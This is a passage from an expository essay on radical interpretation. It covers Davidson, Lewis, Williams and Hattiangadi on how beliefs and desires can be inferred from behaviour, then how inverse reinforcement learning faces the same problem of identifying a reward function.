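| The digit is even | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| My sister does not visit tomorrow | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1 |

She ranks the three sentences in the same order under both sets of numbers, but she thinks an even digit is more likely than a visit under the old numbers and less likely under the new ones.

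This matters for meaning too. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson suppose for simplicity that people hold a sentence true when they give it a probability above about a half. Under the old numbers, the woman then holds true that her sister will not visit, and under the new ones, that her sister will. An interpreter who understands neither sentence yet, and who wants the sentences she holds true to be true, will look for different meanings depending on which numbers he has.

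The new numbers also change what she treats as evidence. Suppose her football team has a 40% chance of winning tomorrow, a win is worth 1 to her, and a win and a visit together are worth 2. She thinks the two are unrelated, so their joint probability is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. On the new numbers this becomes 0.16 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.32, while the probability of a win rises to 0.6, like that of a visit. If she then learns that her team has won, the probability of a visit falls from 0.6 to 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53, so a win is now evidence against a visit from her sister. Davidson relies on these same relations of evidence to interpret words that are remote from observation.

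Davidson's plainest cases are unaffected. If the woman is standing in a downpour and certain that it is raining, the sentence "It is raining" is no longer news to her, so its desirability is 0. Then 1 + c × d is 1, and the probability stays at 1 whatever the value of c. The problem arises with sentences she is less than certain of and has feelings about.

Davidson might let charity choose between the sets of numbers. An interpreter could prefer the set on which she sees no connection between her team and her sister, because he sees none either. That seems sensible, and he might do it while assigning meanings. But then charity, rather than the theorem, separates her beliefs from her desires, and this is charity about the odds, where Davidson's argument for it was weakest.

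The choice would disappear if her desires had no limit in either direction, because then only c = 0 would keep 1 + c × d above zero for every sentence. Some decision theorists think limitless desires are irrational, citing the St Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles with every toss of a coin until the coin first lands heads. Someone who always wanted the doubled prize twice as much would give up any fixed sum to play. Even if such desires are reasonable, it would be strange if having beliefs required them.

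### Three attempts at a repair

Other decision theories do fix a person's probabilities, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them can help a radical interpreter, who faces a trilemma. A representation theorem may leave open what the subject believes (underdetermination), as in Jeffrey's theory. It may set conditions that no actual person's preferences could satisfy (inapplicability). Or it may need information that the interpreter has no way to get (inaccessibility).

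Savage's theory fixes the probabilities by requiring many more preferences. For every possible outcome, the subject must rank a *constant act*, which has that outcome in every state. Suppose Karla thinks there is some chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone. She then has to rank an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lives on for another 200,000 years, even though she knows that no such act is possible. In 2018 Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that a version of the theory needs only two constant acts, but it shouldn't need any. Savage also leaves it to the theorist to list the possible states and outcomes, and the subject may not divide up the world in the same way.

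This is a problem for Davidson and Lewis because they use decision theory to say what it is to have beliefs and desires. If that includes having preferences about constant acts, then people who have no preferences about impossible acts have no beliefs. The problem would not bother an economist who wants a useful approximation of how people choose.

James Joyce keeps Jeffrey's theory and adds a second ranking of propositions, by how likely the subject thinks they are. If the two rankings have the right structure, together they determine a single set of probabilities. In the case of the sister and the banknote, we would add that the woman thinks an even digit is more likely than a visit. But the interpreter was trying to find this out, and he cannot get it from her preferences. This is no objection to Joyce's theory, since he was not trying to reduce belief to preference.

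Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditionals, and enough of these would fix a person's probabilities. For example, a dinner guest might prefer learning that there will be white wine if there is chicken to learning that there will be beer if there is beef. But if an interpreter offers her a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, he learns only which meal she prefers. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that no choice he could offer would reveal what she thinks of the two conditionals. Davidson's interpreter can at least present her with the sentences. However, Bradley's "if" cannot be defined from "not both", so the interpreter cannot recognise it until he has begun to interpret her other words. To interpret those words, he needs to know which sentences she holds true, which is what the conditionals were supposed to help him find out.

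Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do not claim to have ruled out every possible theory, but they see little prospect of one that works. It would have to make demands modest enough for every creature with beliefs to meet, yet strong enough to determine what those beliefs are. The repairs so far support their view.

Davidson could also respond that the leftover choice between interpretations is harmless. In 1980 he compared indeterminacy in interpretation to the choice between measuring weight in grams or ounces, and in 1991 to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about whether Karla thinks snow is more likely in London or in Copenhagen. Davidson could answer that when two interpretations fit all the evidence, there may be no further fact on which they differ.

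The comparison with temperature works for Ramsey's utilities, where only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but not here. A day that is hotter than another in Fahrenheit is also hotter in Centigrade, whereas which of two events the umbrella woman thinks more likely depends on which of the two sets of numbers we use. Davidson may still insist that there is no fact of the matter, but then he has to say so about something as ordinary as whether she expects her sister tomorrow.

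## Lewis's Karl and the principle of humanity

David Lewis was much less willing than Davidson to say that there is no fact of the matter. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which grew out of a conversation with Davidson and shares its title with Davidson's paper, Lewis asks how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, desires and means. He assumes that they determine this as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs.

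Lewis's interpreter starts with every physical fact about Karl, including the light and sound that reach him, the charge of each particle in his body, his whole history, and how he would have moved if things had gone differently. The interpreter must work out from these facts Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in Karl's, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. In Lewis's examples, Karl speaks something close to Pig Latin. Until we know what "ownsnay isyay itewhay" means, learning that Karl believes it does not tell us that he believes snow is white.

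### Six principles

Lewis takes his constraints from common sense. Everyone has a rough theory of how people's beliefs and desires relate to what they see and do, and Lewis thinks this theory defines the words "belief" and "desire". A system of beliefs and desires can be Karl's only if it more or less conforms to this theory. Lewis states the theory as six principles and admits he may have missed some.

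Four of Lewis's principles concern language. Truthfulness connects Karl's attitudes with his meanings. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to shout it when there is no lion, believe there is one when he hears it, and expect the same of the people he talks to. Generativity requires a finite and fairly simple set of rules that gives the meanings of all his sentences. Manifestation requires that the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes, unless he has reason to deceive. The Triangle Principle requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

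The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires according to which it is good for his arm to go up. Lewis would like to put this in terms of decision theory, so that of everything Karl could do at a given moment, what he does has the highest expected utility. By behaviour Lewis means bodily movement. Karl's fingers moving along certain paths is behaviour, but signing a cheque is not, because calling it that already attributes an intention to him.

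This principle excludes the perverse reading of the umbrella woman, on which she loves the rain and picks the worse option every morning. It does so by definition, without any new evidence about her. It does not help divide the 3 between belief and desire, since every division gives her equally good reasons for her choices. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, discusses a stranger reading that also passes, the "option-fatalist", who is always certain that what she does is the only thing she can do. This reading passes because her only option is also her best one, whatever she wants.

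Lewis therefore needs the Principle of Charity, which requires Karl to believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. The interpreter has to judge this by his own opinions, and Lewis asks whether the interpreter should instead use opinions he doesn't hold.

Lewis also disagreed with Davidson's choice to start from the sentences a speaker holds true. He thought this paid too much attention to language and wasted what the rest of Karl's behaviour could reveal. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, treating speech as just one more kind of movement to explain, and then use them to find what Karl's words mean. If the problem could not be split up like this, he was content to solve for beliefs, desires and meanings together, since an imaginary interpreter can try every possible solution.

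### From charity to humanity

A crude principle of charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other principles permit. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for understandable error. We should not attribute one of our beliefs to Karl if his life has given him no reason to share it, and we should expect him to make any mistake we would have made with his evidence and training.

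He suggests a more exact version. There must be some method M of forming beliefs from evidence, and some set V of basic values, such that approximately

M(our evidence) = our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) = our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires

Karl can then differ from us a great deal while reasoning as we do and having the same basic values. The word "approximately" allows for the ways his upbringing may have changed M and V themselves. For example, he may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisations, or may have learned to like raw eel.

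Lewis called this charity, but it is close to what Richard Grandy had named the principle of humanity in 1973. Grandy proposed that an interpreter should make the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar to the interpreter's own as possible. In his example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight. An interpreter who wants Paul's beliefs to be true will take him to be talking, correctly, about the hidden man. But Paul has no way of knowing about that man, so Grandy's interpreter instead attributes to him the false beliefs that the man in view is drinking a martini and is a philosopher.

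The difference affects Paul's desires too. Suppose he walks across the room to the man with the water. He may want to talk philosophy if he is mistaken about who the man is, or to avoid it if he is not.

Lewis's formula is less definite than it looks, because it requires only *some* shared method. In the version of the umbrella case where the woman has just moved, suppose she saw 100 grey mornings in her old town, 60 of them followed by rain, and has seen 20 here, 6 of them followed by rain. The observer has lived here all his life and has seen rain follow 30% of grey mornings. He might be counting every grey morning he has ever seen, or only those in the town where he is now. Both methods give him 30%, so his own history doesn't show which he uses. Applied to her history, the first gives 66 in 120, or 55%, and the second gives 6 in 20, or 30%. The first method therefore puts the badness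 of a soaking for her at about 5.5 and the second at 10, and both methods satisfy the improved principle.

### People who reason badly

In the 1970s and 1980s psychologists found that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about an outspoken woman called Linda who cared deeply about discrimination. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stephen Stich, and Paul Thagard with Richard Nisbett, used findings like these against strong principles of charity. If interpretation required people to reason well, the psychologists would have to be misinterpreting their subjects, and we could reject their experimental findings on the basis of a principle about meaning alone.

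A follower of Grandy or Lewis can accept the findings. Most interpreters are also tempted by the wrong answer about Linda, so they can attribute the mistake to others and still find it intelligible. The shared method M can be a bad one, as long as we use it too.

Many philosophers nevertheless read Lewis as saying that the correct interpretation of Karl makes him as rational as possible, given his evidence and behaviour. Elliott calls this a myth. He quotes Lewis's 1994 remark that our rationality is "very imperfect", that ordinary people know this, and that common sense is a theory of "near-enough rationality". An interpretation can therefore make Karl *too* rational. Suppose he gives the usual wrong answer about Linda. An interpreter who maximised Karl's rationality would look for an excuse, perhaps that Karl took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Such an excuse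 will sometimes be correct, but this interpreter has to prefer one whenever it fits, whereas Lewis's interpreter can conclude that Karl made a common mistake.

Elliott's reading makes Lewis's theory more plausible but makes an interpreter's work harder. "Near enough" allows the umbrella woman to overestimate the chance of rain, but the observer cannot tell from it whether she overestimates by five percentage points or thirty. Researchers could measure such errors, but Lewis wanted the principles to contain only common sense, because he thought we would otherwise no longer be talking about belief and desire.

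### Priors, values and fit

In 1983, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals", Lewis described a simplified model of the whole problem, which Elliott reconstructs. It uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be. A probability distribution P says how plausible the subject finds each world before she has any evidence, and a utility function U says how much she wants each world to be the actual one. When evidence e arrives, she rules out the worlds that conflict with it and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The value of doing b is then

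the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w, given b and e) × U(w)

P and U *fit* her if, for any evidence she might receive, including evidence that never arrives, she would then do something with the highest value. In Elliott's example, Karl fears clowns because he is in a state that would make him run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never sees any.

Lewis knew that the model was too simple. It leaves out intentions, for instance, and does not allow basic desires to change. But it lets an observer learn more about the umbrella woman than her choices on grey mornings revealed. Suppose she sees that it is already raining. On any interpretation, she now gives rain a probability of 1, so she will take the umbrella whenever the trouble of carrying it is less bad than a soaking. If the most trouble she will accept rises from 3 on grey mornings to 10 now, a soaking is as bad as 10 units of trouble,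 and her probability of rain on a grey morning must be 30%. The observer doesn't need to offer her bets or ask her questions, but he has to assume that she believes what she sees and that seeing the rain doesn't change how much she minds a soaking.

Other readings survive even this. Suppose she thinks rain is only 3/17 likely on a grey morning, or about 18%, and everything matters twice as much to her on wet days, so that a soaking costs her 20 and carrying the umbrella costs 2c. On a grey morning, leaving the umbrella costs her 3/17 × 20 on average, and taking it costs

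14/17 × c + 3/17 × 2c = 20/17 × c

so she takes it when c is below 3. When she sees rain, she compares 2c with 20 and takes it when c is below 10.

| Chance of rain on a grey morning | Cost of a soaking | Limit on a grey morning | Limit once she sees rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 18%, and everything counts double on wet days | 20 | 3 | 10 |

The third reading also matches the first given any other evidence about the weather. A forecast that triples the odds of rain on one reading triples them on the other, and the doubled stakes still offset the difference in odds. This is again the problem of state-dependent utilities, which remains even when we know what she would do in every possible situation.

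Lewis expected that fit alone would leave too many possible interpretations, so he added limits on what a person can intelligibly believe and want. Some limit basic desires. Tastes differ, but he thought a basic desire for a saucer of mud would make no sense. Others limit what people find plausible before they have evidence. The rest rule out *gerrymandered* contents, which lump together things that have nothing in common. For example, an interpreter should not attribute to Karl a basic desire to live for an even number of weeks if he was born on a Monday and to live long otherwise. If Karl knows he was born on a Tuesday, this desire might lead him to act just as he would if he simply wanted a long life.

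Philosophers have argued most about gerrymandering. Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are better candidates for what a person has in mind. Hilary Putnam had objected that limits of this sort are just more theory, which itself needs interpreting. Lewis replied that a correct interpretation has to obey the limit whether or not the subject believes in it. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds this reply wholly persuasive, but notes that Lewis worked out the limit for words, by restricting what a predicate can stand for. He doubts that it carries over to thoughts unless they also contain something like words. Elliott considers naturalness one factor among several and not essential to Lewis's view.

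None of these limits does much to rule out the third reading of the umbrella woman. She might well be busier on wet days, and everything might matter more to her then. If three in ten grey mornings have turned wet in her experience, putting the chance of rain at 18% is optimistic, but plenty of people are more optimistic than that.

### Karl in a bubble

Lewis sketched a far more extreme case in 1984, which J. Robert G. Williams worked out in detail in *Representational Scepticism* (2016). Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. On the sensible interpretation, he thinks he lives in a normal world and would rather be rich in it than poor. On the other interpretation, he thinks things behave as usual only within a few hundred miles of him. He would rather be rich than poor in a world like that, and he does not care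 what happens in normal ones. Both interpretations give him the same reason to hit the seesaw.

The trick works for everything else Karl does. Pair every normal world with a bubble twin that looks the same from where Karl is and has only a void further out. Karl sees and does exactly the same things in both. Consider one such pair, in which he hits the seesaw and gets rich. Suppose that on the sensible interpretation he would give the normal world 99% if he knew he was in one of the two, and that its utility is 10 and its twin's is 0. The pair is worth

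0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

If we now exchange both the probabilities and the utilities, the normal world gets 1% and a utility of 0, the twin gets 99% and a utility of 10, and the pair is still worth 9.9. Doing this in every pair leaves the value of each action the same. New evidence cannot help, because anything Karl might see is equally true in both worlds of a pair. Williams shows that moving all of a pair's probability to the twin, or dividing it equally between the two worlds, would also work, provided the pair as a whole keeps its probability and value.

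The choice of interpretation would matter a great deal to someone acting on Karl's behalf. On the bubble interpretation, Karl is indifferent between being rich and poor in a normal world, and the actual world is presumably normal. A friend who accepted that interpretation would therefore have no reason to give him money.

The proof uses Jeffrey's decision theory, which values an action by how welcome the news of it would be. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, which values an action by what it would bring about, and Williams found that Lewis's original argument fails under that theory. But Williams does not think this resolves the puzzle, and he goes on to generalise the argument.

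One could also respond to the puzzle by concluding that no one has thoughts about distant stars as opposed to a local appearance of stars. Williams compares this with George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that nothing exists outside minds and their ideas. If no two worlds could differ without a difference in experience, there would be no twins to exchange. Williams and Lewis both wanted to hold that people can think about distant stars, so they needed another constraint.

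Lewis had already said in 1974 that if such a proof gave him two very different solutions that both met all the constraints perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. This is reasonable when the rival solution is as mad as the bubble. But it also means that no proof could have convinced him that Karl's mind is indeterminate in this way, however ordinary the two solutions were.

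### Making Karl responsive to reasons

In *Reply to critics*, Williams defends the remedy he proposed in his book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He distinguishes structural rationality from substantive rationality. A person is structurally rational when her attitudes fit together, as when she wants the means to what she wants. She is substantively rational when she responds to reasons, believing what the evidence supports and wanting what there is reason to want. On the bubble interpretation, Karl's attitudes fit together, but nothing he has seen gives him a reason to think that the world stops a few hundred miles away. Williams holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes Karl as rational as possible in both ways, which rules out the bubble interpretation.

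The interpreter has to supply the remedy's standard for what counts as a reason. This hardly matters in the case of the void, since almost everyone agrees that seeing an ordinary street is no evidence for a void. The remedy is much more contentious for the umbrella woman because, like charity about the odds, it assumes that she judges them well. Williams holds the maximising view that Elliott thinks people wrongly attribute to Lewis, and a woman who is habitually optimistic about the weather would be a counterexample to it.

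Adding constraints creates another problem, because they can conflict. Hattiangadi (2014) argued in a seminar abstract that there is no acceptable way of combining them, and she returned to the subject in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem* (2020). Each constraint is like a voter who ranks the possible interpretations of Karl. If charity ranks three of them A, B, C, rationalization ranks them B, C, A, and naturalness ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting produces a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of plausible conditions, one of which is that no single voter always gets his way. Hattiangadi considers several ways of escaping Arrow's theorem, argues that none of them makes sense for radical interpretation,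 and concludes that radical interpretation is impossible.

Elliott replies that this divides the constraints in the wrong place. If charity considers only Karl's actual evidence and rationalization only his actual behaviour, neither takes account of what he would have done with different evidence, so no combination of them can either. The resulting interpretation would miss Karl's fear of clowns if he had never met one. Lewis instead considers evidence and behaviour together under fit, which comes first. The limits on content are mainly for choosing between interpretations that fit equally well. In response to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma, Elliott similarly argues that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs.

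In Arrow's terms, this makes fit close to a dictator. Overruling a constraint isn't unfair, as overruling voters would be, but giving fit strict priority creates a different problem. Suppose that one Tuesday the umbrella woman is thinking about something else and leaves her umbrella at home, although the trouble is only 1. An interpretation on which she wants to get wet that Tuesday fits her behaviour better than one on which she made a mistake. Everyone would choose the mistake, so either humanity must sometimes outweigh fit, which brings back the problem of how to weigh them, or fit must mean something looser than matching everything she does.

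### Karl as one of a kind

Lewis did loosen it, though he had larger exceptions in mind than a forgotten umbrella. In a postscript to the 1974 paper, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) says he had stated the problem too individualistically. He draws a comparison with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state normally does. Suppose one calculator is made with a defect, so that the state does something else. If we had only that calculator to study, we would have no reason to interpret the state as storing the number. But because we know the model, we rightly say that the defective one also has the number in register 17 when it is in that state.

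Lewis interprets people in the same way. An interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's kind as a whole, assigning beliefs and desires to physical states according to what those states usually do in members of the kind. The interpreter should then see which of those states Karl is in. Karl might believe he is a fool and want to be famous even though neither attitude makes the best sense of his own behaviour.

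Lewis's revised view allows a possibility that the Rationalization Principle had ruled out. Suppose the umbrella woman is in a state that makes nearly everyone else run out into the rain but, because of some peculiarity in her brain, makes her reach for an umbrella. On the revised view, she loves the rain but acts against that love. The perverse reading could therefore be true of her, though not of most people, since a state that usually had this effect would not be a love of rain. Her behaviour would never reveal this, so an interpreter would have to examine her brain and compare it with other people's.

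The interpreter would also have to decide who the other people are. If someone belongs to several kinds, and the best schemes for those kinds disagree about her, Lewis accepts that her attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. He suggests attributing to her only what the schemes agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns. He even allows that human brains, unlike calculators, may differ so much from one another that the relevant kind contains only Karl and versions of him as he might have been. The correction would then make little difference, and the interpreter would have to go back to studying only Karl.

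## Inverse reinforcement learning with an assumed planner

Lewis imagined a being that does the interpreting, and computer scientists have since turned part of its work into algorithms. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer assumes a particular planner and looks for a reward function that would have led that planner to produce the person's behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell offered three ways of solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

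The method keeps Lewis's Rationalization Principle, because the reward function has to give the person good reasons for what she does. It drops his Charity about values, so it admits any reward function that explains the behaviour, even one that gives a high score to a saucer of mud. But the standard version requires more charity about beliefs than Lewis did, because it assumes that the person knows how the world works, including the true probability of each action's possible outcomes.

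### A reward of zero everywhere

Suppose the umbrella woman spends her free afternoons at home or in a café across the road. Every five minutes she either stays or crosses over. The observer sees that she always crosses from home to the café and never leaves the café. Let h be the reward for five minutes that begin at home and c the reward for five minutes that begin in the café, with a discount factor of 0.9. If she is in the café and stays, she gets c + 0.9c + 0.81c and so on, which adds up to 10c. If she is at home, crosses over and then stays, she gets h + 0.9 × 10c, or h + 9c.

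Ng and Russell assume that the person's policy is optimal. The woman gets the same reward for the current five minutes whatever she does next, so her policy is optimal exactly when the café is at least as good a place to be as home:

10c ≥ h + 9c

This simplifies to c ≥ h. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition for any number of states:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the person takes the observed action, Pₐ is the same table for an alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The second bracket multiplied by R gives the value of each state to someone who follows the observed policy. The first bracket compares where the observed action leads, on average, with where the alternative leads. The inequality must hold for every state and every alternative action.

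In the café case, c = 1 and h = 0 meet the condition, and so do c = 100 and h = 99, or c = −5 and h = −50. So does a reward of zero in both places, since the woman then gains nothing by choosing differently. A zero reward fits any behaviour, because if R is zero, the left side is zero too, and every policy is optimal.

Ng and Russell added two criteria for choosing among the solutions. First, they preferred reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best one by as much as possible. Scaling up all the rewards would widen this gap without limit, so they capped the size of the rewards. Second, they preferred small rewards, using a penalty that tends to leave most states with a reward of zero.

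In the café case, the gap is 0.9 × (c − h) in each place. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest gap comes from c = 1 and h = −1, so the observer concludes that the woman dislikes being at home as much as she likes being in the café, though nothing she did suggests this. If he also subtracts a penalty of more than 1.8 for each unit of reward from the sum of the two gaps, he gets zero for both places again. Ng and Russell were right to call their criteria heuristics, because the criteria make the problem easy to solve on a computer but are not evidence about what anyone wants.

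### What mistakes reveal

People do not always take the best action, and Ng and Russell themselves named this as a problem for later work. The usual response is to assume *noisy rationality*, on which better actions are exponentially more likely:

probability of action a = exp(β × Q(a)) / sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over every available action b

Here Q(a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect if she does a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks the best action, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost always choosing the best action when β is large. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined an observer's prior opinions with evidence from such choices to get a probability for each possible reward function instead of a single answer.

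Take a choice between two options with no later consequences, and suppose the woman picks the first 73% of the time. The formula gives

β × (difference in reward) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

Her choices could mean that β is 1 and the first option is better by 1. They could also mean that she is a careful chooser with β = 10 and the option is better by only 0.1, or a careless one with β = 0.1 and it is better by 10. Again, the observer can infer only the product of two unknowns, here β and the difference in value. A negative β would bring back the perverse reading, which the method excludes only by assuming that β is positive.

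If β is the same for all her choices, not knowing it does little harm, because a wrong value scales every inferred difference in reward by the same factor. But suppose she chooses her jam absent-mindedly and her doctor with care, and picks her favourite 73% of the time in both cases. An observer who uses one β for both will conclude that the two choices matter equally to her. In fact she must care more about the jam, since she picks her favourite just as often while paying less attention. Developers who train AI systems on people's comparisons also commonly assume noisy rationality, so they face the same difficulty.

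Noise also helps the observer. While the woman chose perfectly, he could learn only that c is at least h. Suppose instead that when she is at home, she crosses to the café 71% of the time, and that he knows β is 1. Then 0.9 × (c − h) is about 0.9, so the café is better by about 1. He can tell how strong her preference is from how often she stays at home. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisily rational behaviour narrows down the reward function further than perfect behaviour does. But they point out that comparisons reveal the strength of preferences only because of the precise form of the noise. If the woman tossed a coin on one occasion in five and otherwise chose perfectly, he could not tell from her mistakes how much she likes the café.

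The level at which people make mistakes matters as well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the routes that drivers take. They wanted a model that matched the drivers' average use of each kind of road and each kind of turn, and that otherwise showed no preference for one route over another. Of all the models that match these averages, they therefore took the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the routes. When actions have certain outcomes, this leads to

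probability of a route = exp(total reward of the route) / Z

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula resembles noisy rationality but applies to whole routes, where the earlier one applies to single decisions.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. The first two share a road out of A and then divide, while the third follows a separate road. Under the new formula, a driver takes each route a third of the time. If the noise is in each decision, she takes the third route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, because she chooses evenly between two roads at A and again where the shared road divides.

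Conversely, suppose the driver takes each route a third of the time. If she chooses noisily among whole routes, she likes all three equally. If she chooses noisily at each decision, she takes the shared road two times out of three, so with β at 1 she must value the routes along it more than the third by ln 2, or about 0.7. The observer therefore infers different desires from the same trips, depending on which planner he assumes.

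To test their method, Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers covering more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns, and learned a reward for each feature from a fifth of the usable trips. Then they predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predicted route overlapped with 79% of the driver's route by distance. The overlap was 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route and about 77% for one with noise in individual decisions.

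This is good evidence that the method predicts what drivers do, but weaker evidence about what they want. A driver who wrongly believes that small streets are always jammed will avoid them, and the method will record this as a dislike of small streets. The prediction is just as good whether she dislikes small streets or is mistaken about them, but someone recommending routes to her would want to know which is true.

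### What the right planner leaves open

Even if the woman is noisily rational and the observer knows β, he can add 3 to her reward for every five minutes, wherever she spends them, without changing his predictions, because every plan gains the same 30. This constant would matter only to someone who could make her afternoon longer or shorter.

A less obvious freedom is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The observer gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and changes the reward for going from s to the next state s′:

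new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The woman's reward increases by γΦ(s′) when she reaches state s′ and decreases by Φ(s′) at the next step. She discounts the decrease by γ, so the two changes cancel. Only −Φ of her starting state remains, and her choices can't affect that.

Let Φ be 20 for the café and 0 for home. If the café is worth 1 and home 0 to begin with, the two reward functions are these:

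| In these five minutes she | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the café | 0 | 18 |
| Stays in the café | 1 | −1 |
| Leaves the café | 1 | −19 |

On the first reading, she enjoys being in the café. On the second, she dislikes being there, but she loves arriving and hates leaving so much that she goes and stays. With β at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, under both readings she goes to the café 71% of the time when she is at home and stays 71% of the time when she is there.

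Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom observed behaviour leaves in the reward function in general. Their planner differs slightly from noisy rationality, since it maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The k probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the person's behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. The café case has four rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed policy.

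Much of this freedom is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank every possible policy in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and changes that preserve the average reward of each action. Noisily rational behaviour leaves no other differences undetermined. So an observer with the right planner can rank all the ways the woman might spend such an afternoon, and a robot that acts for her in the same circumstances will not go wrong by picking the second reading. This guarantee is stronger than any Davidson or Lewis could offer, but it depends on an assumption neither of them made, that the interpreter already knows what the person believes and how well she reasons.

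The two readings can lead to different plans when circumstances change. We can treat the discount factor as the chance that her afternoon continues, so 0.9 means that in every five minutes there is a 10% risk of a call from work. On a public holiday the risk is only 1%, and the discount factor is 0.99. On the first reading, she should still go to the café. On the second, she should stay at home, because each five minutes at the café is worth −1 to her and she can expect about a hundred of them. If the first reading is true and a robot plans her holiday using the second, her regret is 99, on a scale where five minutes in the café are worth 1.

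The observer can also use the holiday to find out which reading is true, by watching her choose for herself that day. When she is at home, the probability that she will cross over is 73% under the first reading and 31% under the second. Cao and colleagues prove that this method works quite generally. If an observer sees behaviour under two discount rates, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, then either no reward function fits both sets of behaviour or the reward function is fixed up to a constant. If none fits, the observer learns that one of his assumptions is false.

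A known deadline can have the same effect. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour before a fixed end time also determines the reward function up to a constant. Suppose the woman is at home and has to leave for dinner in five minutes. On the first reading, she gains nothing by crossing over now, so she is as likely to go as to stay. On the second, she gains 18, so she is almost certain to go.

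Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a person's reward function. It is *representational* when two reward functions express the same preferences, and *experimental* when the observer has not yet seen the person in a situation where the candidate reward functions predict different behaviour. They show that a learner who chooses the environments well can eliminate experimental uncertainty, in some cases with only a few environments. Cao and colleagues describe this result as identifying the reward of each state up to scale and a constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies a learner that aims to generalise to new tasks, and notes that most earlier work had used data from one fixed environment.

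Lewis asked for something similar when he required Karl's beliefs and desires to fit what Karl would do given any evidence. But watching someone in several environments helps only if she wants the same things in all of them. The woman may like the café better on holidays, which is the problem of state-dependent utilities again.

New environments bring a further problem when the results of an action are uncertain. Say the woman finds a free table in the café half the time. Perhaps crossing the road is worth 2 to her when she gets a table and 0 when she does not, or perhaps it is the other way round, because she would rather have the walk. Both average 1, so she behaves the same either way. If the café then expands and always has a table, the trip is worth 2 on the first reading and 0 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities differ between the old environment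 and the new one, the average reward that the observer has learned for an action can be any number in the new one. The result depends on letting rewards vary with what happens next, so an observer can avoid it by assuming that rewards depend only on the current state and action.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

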